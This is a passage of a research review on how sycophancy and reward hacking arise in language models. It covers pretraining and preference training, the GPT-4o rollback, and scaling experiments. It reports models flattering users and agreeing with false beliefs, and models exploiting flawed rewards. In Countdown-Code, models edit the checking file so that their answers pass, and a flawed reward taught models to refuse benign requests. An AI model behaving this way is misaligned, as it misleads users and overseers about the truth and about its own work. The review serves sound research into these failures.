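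A working direction for sycophancy was present after only 0.22% of pretraining. The representation may have formed even earlier, because the extraction method requires a model that can write coherent text. In a second model, Apertus 8B, a direction was present in the first available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also made the fully trained chat model more sycophantic, so post-training had not replaced them with something unrelated. However, the directions did change during pretraining. For the traits in the study, the earliest directions typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining (1 would mean they were identical).

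This shows that a model learns very early what sycophantic text is like, but not that it tends to be sycophantic when nobody steers it. A network trained on fiction, letters and forum posts has to predict what flatterers write, and it can do so without being sycophantic itself, just as a novelist can write a flatterer without being one.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering with the direction had less effect after DPO, which they describe as suppression. Yang and colleagues, however, found that DPO raised the same model's score on all three benchmarks. Both findings can hold, because a model can become harder to steer toward a trait while showing more of it without steering. If its ordinary replies are already more sycophantic, steering also has less room to increase the score.

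### What only retraining can settle

SFT uses the same form of loss as pretraining, so if sycophancy changes at that stage, the cause is probably the data, the chat format or the additional training rather than a new kind of objective. Comparing checkpoints can't show which of the three is responsible. The experiment with 200 examples shows that one form of sycophancy can appear without explicit examples of it in the training data, though such examples may still increase it.

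Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset activated a sycophancy direction to find out which data contributed to sycophancy. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three pipelines, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each pipeline were all SFT datasets. However, these datasets tended to contain personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the scores may partly reflect tone. Even an accurate score would show only that a dataset contains sycophantic text, not how much a model learned from it.

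The source of the SFT data also makes it harder to tell which stage causes sycophancy. Much of the data is synthetic text from frontier models that had already been through preference training. If those models had learned to flatter people, a new model trained to imitate their responses would first show sycophancy at SFT, even though it originated in the earlier models' preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't detect this.

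To test whether SFT data can pass on sycophancy from a preference-trained model, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts. One copy would learn from responses by a preference-trained model, and the other from responses of similar quality by a model or people without that influence. If only the first copy became sycophantic, the cause would be the preference training of the model that wrote its responses, even though a comparison of checkpoints would show the sycophancy appearing during SFT.

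## How do preference training and its data add sycophancy?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their judgments learns to agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in a public set of human judgments from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They used these features to predict which response people had preferred.

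The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness, so whenever a user was wrong, the data favored both agreeing with the user and telling the truth.

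To see which effect was stronger, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Human judges also preferred explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

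These sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The researchers suggest that a highly capable but sycophantic model might write similar replies. If so, greater capability would increase the reward for sycophancy even if the judges' standards stayed the same.

### What happened during reinforcement learning

Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy while Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. Two forms increased during this training, though both were present before it began. The model's feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them, and the model more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

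The same preference model had a different effect when the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model. When they chose from more responses, the ones they picked were less likely to repeat mistakes about poems or change answers to suit the user. The two procedures used different starting models and prompts, so the study can't show why the results differed.

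A better-controlled comparison kept the candidate responses the same and changed only the judge. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers drew 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic. The Claude 2 preference model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The choice of judge therefore made a large difference, although the Claude 2 preference model still chose truthful responses more often than the sycophantic model produced them.

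### How training amplifies a small advantage

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward should increase sycophancy. They started from the RLHF objective given earlier, in which β sets the penalty for drifting from a reference model. If training finds the best possible policy, that policy is

π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

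where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this penalty strength.) Training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that grows with its reward.

Now take prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the rate of agreement is

E_π*[*A*] − E_ref[*A*] = Cov_ref(*A*, e^(*r*/β)) / *Z*

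Sycophancy on a prompt therefore rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. If β is large, this happens when agreeing responses have a higher average reward. If β is small, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough to raise sycophancy, even when most agreeing responses have low rewards.

Suppose 30% of the reference model's responses are sycophantic, each earns 0.5 more reward than an honest response, and β is 0.5. Each sycophantic response then gets e^(0.5/0.5) = 2.72 times the weight of an honest one, and the new rate is

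0.30 × 2.72 / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70) = 54%

If sycophantic responses have no reward advantage, the rate stays at 30%. The table shows what happens when the other numbers change.

| Starting rate | Reward advantage | β | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

Greater capability could make preference training either less or more harmful. A model with more knowledge may rarely agree with false claims before this training, as in the last row, where training adds only 3 percentage points. But a model that writes more persuasively may get a larger advantage when it does agree, as in the fourth row.

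### Where the advantage comes from, and how to remove it

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward advantage of agreement to comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the reward model can fit the judgments exactly, the average advantage has the same sign as the judges' average log-odds of preferring agreement.

Counting which response wins more often can give the wrong answer about which kind the reward model will score higher on average. Suppose judges favor the agreeing response by 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten, and the correcting response by 99% to 1% in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 = −0.09, so the reward model will score correction slightly higher on average, even though agreement wins most pairs.

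Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = max(0, β log(*m*₁/*m*₀))

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. In the main example, λ is 0.5 × log(2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the advantage and returns the rate to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, the corrected one stays closest to the ordinary result of RLHF. In principle, it should therefore keep as much as possible of what the model gained from training.

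They did not test the correction. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy in the reference model remains.

To test the theory's main prediction, the researchers took a set of questions that each included a false suggestion from the user. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

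This supports the prediction about direction, but it doesn't show how much sycophancy RLHF adds in practice. The scored responses came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, and they may differ from those a model would write without such instructions. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

### Sycophancy from data that shows none

In Shapira and colleagues' account, sycophancy starts with judges who favor agreement. But Blank and colleagues found a large increase in sycophancy where the preference data showed no such bias. They tested Olmo 3 7B with objections that named no alternative answer, such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, while its MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 56.3% to 57.5%.

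The DPO data contained about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This approach, called delta learning, assumes that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two teachers. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 models. The rest were multi-turn conversations.

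Blank and colleagues searched these conversations for a model wrongly giving in to a user. They found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement. They then had a language model check all the pairs, and it found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

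So the data mostly favored correcting false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues' formula could still describe the trained model, because the model may have learned a preference for giving in on prompts unlike those in the data. But that preference couldn't have come from judges who reward agreement.

The effect also didn't come from a small set of bad examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely associated with the behavior change did not reduce sycophancy. When the researchers trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs, the student's sycophancy rate rose from 14% with 10,000 pairs to 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000.

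### Changing the teachers

To test whether the teachers were responsible, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and had different models write the responses. They used nine teachers from three families and trained 15 new students, always taking both teachers from the same family. The best predictor they proposed was

log(sycophancy rate of the chosen teacher / sycophancy rate of the rejected teacher)

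which explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). The choice of a ratio follows from how DPO works. If one teacher writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, DPO rewards a response according to how much more likely the chosen teacher is to write it.

The label reversal described at the start had the largest effect, cutting the student's rate from 35% to 0.6%, well below the 12% it had after SFT.

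The student trained on reversed labels still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer, so it had not become good at defending the truth. On the full MMLU test it scored only 39.3%, partly because 21% of its responses contained no readable answer. It may have learned from its chosen teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, to repeat its previous answer.

An experiment with Tülu 3 8B avoids this problem. The developers' DPO stage reduced its sycophancy from 11% to 7%. Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same prompts, but took the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Sycophancy rose to 27%, while accuracy on MMLU stayed about the same. Some training settings may have differed from the developers', but the different responses are the most likely reason DPO raised sycophancy in one case and lowered it in the other.

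The training objective also affects sycophancy. The researchers trained Olmo 3 with six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses, and sycophancy reached between 32% and 45%. One of these results is unreliable because almost half of that model's second answers were unreadable. With SFT on the chosen responses alone, sycophancy reached only 21%. The student seems to learn more of its sycophancy from the contrast between the teachers' responses than from imitating the chosen responses.

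### Capability can act through the data

Developers choose strong teachers because they write better responses. In the Qwen3 family, the strongest teacher is also the most likely to give in to a vague objection. A developer who switches to a stronger teacher may therefore make the student more sycophantic, even if the student's own size and knowledge don't change. In the causal diagram, this path is

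teacher's capability → preference data → student's behavior

Capability and data are therefore not independent causes. If researchers hold the data fixed, they can't see how a teacher model's capability affects the student's sycophancy through the data. If they instead compare older and newer models, the newer ones may have had stronger teachers, and the researchers could easily blame the students' own capability for sycophancy that came from the data.

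It is less clear which property of the teacher matters. Blank and colleagues emphasize its sycophancy, but the strongest teachers often differ from the weakest in both capability and sycophancy. Two pairs of teachers help separate the two properties, because in each pair the more capable teacher was less sycophantic.

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Student's sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B (more capable) | OLMo 2 7B (more sycophantic) | 11.9% |
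| OLMo 2 7B (more sycophantic) | OLMo 2 32B (more capable) | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (more capable) | Qwen3 4B (slightly more sycophantic) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (slightly more sycophantic) | Qwen3 14B (more capable) | 6.6% |

With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the more sycophantic teacher wrote the chosen responses. With the Qwen3 teachers, the student became much more sycophantic when the more capable teacher wrote them. The two Qwen3 teachers had similar sycophancy rates (5.3% and 6.7%), so that small difference can hardly explain the gap of 18 percentage points between their students.

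The full set of results is just as ambiguous. Across the 16 teacher pairings in the paper's tables, the difference between the teachers' MMLU scores predicts the student's sycophancy about as well as the ratio of their sycophancy rates (R² of about 0.80 and 0.77). The MMLU difference might matter because students learn from strong teachers to follow instructions more closely. Several of the objections are instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately", so a model that follows instructions better might be more likely to change its answer.

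Researchers could separate the two explanations by making a less sycophantic copy of one teacher, for example with Wei and colleagues' synthetic data, and checking that its other skills hadn't changed. They would then train one student on the original's responses and another on the copy's. If the students differed in sycophancy, the teacher's sycophancy would be responsible. All of Blank and colleagues' students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their experiments also can't show whether larger students learn more sycophancy from the same data.

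### Why another study found a smaller increase

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's factual sycophancy by 3 percentage points, while Blank and colleagues found an increase of 19 points. Both teams tested the same published checkpoints, so the difference must come from their tests.

The most likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always named a particular wrong answer. When Blank and colleagues used rebuttals of this kind, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. The rate was already so high before DPO that training could hardly have raised it.

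Other differences between the studies may also matter. Yang and colleagues put half of their rebuttals before the question, and the evidence they invented might persuade a model that would resist a simple objection. They asked open-ended questions and let models explain their answers, while Blank and colleagues asked fairly easy questions and wanted a single letter as the answer.

To test the main explanation, researchers could give both checkpoints Yang and colleagues' questions with a bare objection. If sycophancy then rose sharply after DPO, the form of the objection would explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. Both studies did find that Tülu 3's factual sycophancy fell after the developers' DPO stage.

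### The GPT-4o rollback

A well-known case in a commercial product also involved a change of reward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

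The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

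Shapira and colleagues' theory shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores sycophantic responses 1 point lower than honest ones, while user ratings score them 1 point higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, sycophantic responses are 0.6 points behind, and training makes them less common. If only the weights change, to 40% and 60%, sycophantic responses are 0.2 points ahead, and training makes them more common.

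The case is good evidence that an update can make a product more sycophantic within days. OpenAI describes such updates as new post-training, so growth in model size is an unlikely cause. The case is much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward was responsible, because several things changed at once and OpenAI did not report training a version with only the new reward. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch, and it gave no rate of sycophancy before or after the update in either statement. It also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, the night before it began the rollback, so the recovery had more than one possible cause too.

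In a proper experiment, researchers would train four versions of the model from one checkpoint, with and without the user-rating reward and with and without the other changes, and give all four the same sycophancy test. The results would show whether the new reward was enough to cause the problem or did so only in combination with the other changes.

### Keeping the gains without the sycophancy

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that they could separate sycophancy from the capabilities a model gains from preference training, which suggests that sycophancy is not an unavoidable result of those capabilities. Their team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated Olmo 3 7B's DPO stage on the same preference data but added a penalty to the loss.

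They first found a direction in the SFT model's activations that was associated with sycophantic replies. The penalty measures how much the model's preference for the chosen response depends on this direction:

loss = DPO loss + λ · E[(reliance on the direction)²]

The best version of the method estimated reliance by multiplying the activation along the direction by how sensitive the preference was to small changes in that activation. The model could still represent sycophancy, but training discouraged it from using that representation to tell good responses from bad ones. The researchers call this reliance shaping.

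With a suitable λ, the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks, and its sycophancy stayed near the SFT level. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and Olmo 3 32B. Filtering the data or penalizing individual responses reduced sycophancy only by giving up a similar share of the benchmark gains. The researchers could get the same tradeoff by lowering the learning rate.

This is good evidence that higher benchmark scores do not by themselves make a model sycophantic. It doesn't rule out every capability as a cause, because the benchmarks may not measure how well a model recognizes what a user wants to hear. DPO may have improved that skill too, and the penalty may have stopped the model from using it.

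The result also doesn't show where the sycophancy came from. The teachers' sycophancy, their capability and the contrast between their responses could all affect the student through the same internal direction, so a penalty on that direction would reduce sycophancy whichever of them caused it.

The success of a new loss also doesn't show that the old objective caused the increase. Fel and colleagues prevented the increase by changing the loss and keeping the data, but Tülu 3 showed no increase under ordinary DPO when the responses came from the developers' original mix of models. The increase seems to need both a contrastive objective without such a penalty and responses from certain pairs of teachers.

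## Do stronger models exploit a fixed flawed reward more?

Several teams have kept a flawed reward fixed while training larger policies on it. Exploitation rose with policy size in some of these experiments, stayed level in others and fell in at least one. These results are easier to interpret than comparisons of released models because the researchers set the reward themselves and could compare it with something closer to the true reward.

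### Nine flawed rewards

In the founding study of this kind, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: traffic, an epidemic, the game Riverraid and insulin dosing for diabetes. For each reward, they trained networks whose parameter counts spanned two to four orders of magnitude, then scored them on the true reward.

| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Kind of flaw | True reward as agents grew |
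|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Small penalty for acceleration | Wrong weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Small penalty for lane changes | Wrong weights | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong measure | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Narrow scope | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Low weight on health | Wrong weights | No fall |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Wrong measure | Sudden fall |
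| Riverraid | Low weight on smooth movement | Wrong weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of game score | Wrong measure | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Wrong measure | Gradual fall |

True reward fell in five cases. In four of them it fell suddenly, because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy.

One of these switches happened in a task where self-driving cars had to join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while large networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

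Some invented numbers show why stopping a car on the ramp increased the reward. Suppose 19 cars are on a 1,000-meter stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 drive at 20 meters per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 meters per second and take 40 seconds, while the stopped car takes 600. The average speed rises from 20 to 23.75 meters per second, but the average commute also rises, from 50 to 68 seconds. The stopped car can lower the average speed only so much, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its commute gets longer for as long as it waits.

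Stopping a car seems easier than merging smoothly, so the small networks could probably have done that. They may never have learned that stopping earned more reward, though Pan and colleagues did not test this.

Whether true reward falls seems to depend on the kind of flaw. It fell in only one of the four cases with wrong weights, but in three of the four with a wrong measure and in the single case with a narrow scope. A reward with the wrong weights still includes everything the designers want, so an agent that improves at the task will often do better on the true reward too. If the reward omits a goal, the agent gains no reward by protecting that goal. But nine hand-made examples are too few to establish a rule, and Riverraid's survival reward, discussed earlier, is an exception.

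Checking that a proxy agrees with the true reward does not ensure that the proxy is safe. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, including some where agents hacked the reward. Only the highway task with average speed had a negative correlation.

Increasing a model's size can also have different effects from increasing its capability in other ways. In Riverraid, the reward's low weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. But training an agent on that reward for longer first raised its true reward and then lowered it.

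Two of the five failures depend on what counts as the true reward. The larger epidemic agents imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They failed only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the danger was visible. The larger insulin agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but at greater expense. Someone who cared mainly about health might prefer the larger agents in both cases.

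The study trained no agents on a sound reward, so it can't show what size would have done without the flaws.

### Policies trained against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same problem in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

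They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

with separate values of α and β for each method. Here α describes how much gold reward the policy gains at first, and β how quickly further optimization erodes that gain. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

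Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*n*. The gold gain then peaks at 1.25, when *d* = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak is reached by choosing from about 1,400 responses. Choosing from 60,000 would give a higher proxy score, but the gold gain would fall to 1.16.

The researchers held the reward model fixed and compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but it did not exploit the reward model more. Both policies reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

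Comparing two policy sizes that differ by a factor of five gives only weak evidence for a general rule, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends on comparing the policies at the same KL divergence from their starting points. The larger policy moved less in the same number of training steps, so a comparison at equal steps might have given a different result.

The size of the proxy reward model had a clearer effect. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could optimize against them further before the gold score fell. A developer who enlarges the policy and the reward model together could therefore see less reward hacking, even if enlarging the policy alone made no difference.

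A theory from September 2026 adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *M* be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, *K* the KL divergence the policy may use, and *p* the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than

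σ √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

When *K* is the smaller term, the limit grows with *d* = √*K*, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. When *K* is the larger term, more optimization cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses. The useful amount of optimization therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

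In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold reward rose roughly in line with √log *M* as the number of comparisons, *M*, grew from 600 to 300,000. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log *M* rises by only 40%. The exact form is less certain, because log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log *M*).

This formula does not include the policy's size, but size could affect σ. If nearly all of a larger policy's responses are good, choosing among them improves the result less, which would fit the smaller gain of Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy. Aouad and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the size of the proxy but not of the policy.

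### Three policy sizes and a weak judge

Many open-ended questions have no automatic check, so developers may write a rubric for each prompt and have a language model judge whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies this way on medical and science questions. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

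Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions with the weak judge, this share started at about 39% and rose by about 25 points for all three policy sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

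Most of the wrongly credited answers met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or were merely on the right topic. A 7-billion-parameter model can write such answers as easily as a larger one, which may be why size made no difference. The panel judged the larger policies' answers to be better, but the false share of their new credits grew just as much.

The evidence that the judge matters more than policy size is fairly good but incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only the smallest policy with the strong judge, so we can't tell whether policy size matters with that judge. They also trained each combination of policy and judge only once.

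The strong judge reduced one flaw in the reward but left another in the rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or other unwanted content. Training made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate.

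### A case where larger models hacked less

Jiayu Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward hacking clearly fell as model size increased. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, to answer benign requests about images and refuse risky ones. An outcome-only reward depended mainly on whether the model had refused. An answer-aware reward also gave credit for using words from a reference answer. A much larger model judged whether each response was reward hacking, such as a needless refusal.

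| Parameters | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The payoffs suggest why small models refused too often. The outcome-only reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a benign request, it gave 1.5 points for an answer and −1.5 for a refusal. If a model thinks a request is risky with probability *p*, refusing earns

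3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*)

on average, and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore pays whenever *p* is above one-third. At 40%, refusing earns 0.3 points and answering loses 0.3, although the request is probably benign.

About 36% of the training requests were risky, so a model that couldn't tell risky requests from safe ones would score highest by refusing everything. It would earn about 0.12 points per request, while a model that could tell them apart perfectly would earn about 2. The flaw does the most harm when a model is unsure. If larger models are unsure less often, greater capability should reduce needless refusals without any change to the reward.

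The trend may have causes other than reward hacking. The judge also counted generic or irrelevant answers as hacking, so a small model could have a higher rate just because it understood images poorly. The rates also include bad responses that a model might have given before reinforcement learning. Less hacking did not mean that training helped, either. With the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse responses than its SFT version on 54.9% of requests.

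The better reward lowered the hacking rate by 17.1 percentage points at 2 billion parameters and by 6.4 at 32 billion. In log-odds, the reductions were 0.77 and 0.51. With only 320 test requests, the difference between the two log-odds reductions could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the flaw increased hacking more in small models.

Jiayu Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for most other responses. It gave no credit for understanding the image. Under two of three training algorithms, the hacking rate hardly changed with model size, at 48–53% with one and 67–68% with the other. Under the third, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. The first two results fit the idea that scale helps when the reward gives credit for honest skill, but the third shows this can't be the whole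 explanation. The extreme test also used different training data.

### When does honest skill compete with an exploit?

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose a correct solution and an exploit that always works each earn 1 point. The exploit earns 0.7 points more than the average honest attempt if honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, but only 0.05 more if they succeed 95% of the time.

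Skill narrows this gap only if an honest solution can earn the maximum reward. In the highway task, stopping the cars produces a higher average speed than even a smooth merge, so getting better at merging doesn't remove the incentive to stop. Greater capability is more likely to reduce hacking when models use the exploit to make up for a lack of skill, and to increase it when the exploit earns more reward than the best honest solution.

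### The chance of finding an exploit

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a policy tries. Suppose a training run gives a policy 10,000 attempts at tasks that contain an exploit. If the policy tries the exploit once in 100,000 attempts on average, the chance of finding it during the run is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 10%

If a model tries the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, its chance of finding it during a run is over 99.99%. Two models could have the same incentive and ability to cheat, yet one would find the exploit in almost every run and the other in about one run in ten.

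A small experiment could easily miss the rarer exploit. Three runs would all fail to find it 74% of the time, and a researcher might conclude that the model was safe. If each run made ten times as many attempts, it would have a 63% chance of finding the exploit.

Greater capability can raise or lower this chance. A stronger model may be more likely to notice a loophole, but it may also solve the task honestly so often that it rarely tries anything else. The chance also depends on how hard the loophole is to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models playing the word game Wordle cheated less as the file containing the solution became harder to find.

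Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated finding a flaw from exploiting it. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge and added a bonus for one arbitrary feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start later when the feature had rarely appeared in good answers early in training.

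Skill also affected how quickly the model exploited a bonus after finding it. Exploitation of the format bonus grew unusually slowly, and when the researchers directly asked the model for that format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A stronger model might exploit such a bonus faster, but every run used a model of the same size, so this wasn't tested.

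Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied a much larger set of 325 training runs, using coding problems and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They recorded when hacks first made up at least half of a model's attempts. Taking more attempts per problem could make this happen sooner, as the discovery explanation predicts. But models that hacked more often before training did not always reach that point sooner.

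The order of the problems also mattered. Models that began with easy problems reached this point earlier than models trained with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones clustered late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

They also built a simulator that tracks how likely a model is to solve each problem, cheat on it or do neither. They fitted it to runs of the smaller model, then gave it the larger model's behavior before training. The simulator predicted when hacking would take over in the larger model, with a typical error of 11.3%. This suggests that size affected the timing mainly through how often each model solved problems and cheated at the start. The experiment covered only two sizes from one family, so it's too early to say whether this holds for much larger models.

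### Ability without inclination

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking and largely failed. The group wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed because the tests were incomplete.

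EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%.

The two models were about equally good at finding exploits but differed greatly in how often they tried. This supports the discovery explanation, but the chance of trying an exploit depends on inclination as well as capability, and earlier training can affect inclination. EleutherAI had not yet shown that GPT-OSS would also learn to hack faster during reinforcement learning.

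*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tested this more directly by changing what models had seen before reinforcement learning. Its task asks a model to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and a second file checks it, but the model can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the possibly altered check passes, while the true reward depends on whether the answer solves the original problem.

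Only two of eight models learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and trained them with SFT on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. The models still almost never cheated after SFT, but during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%.

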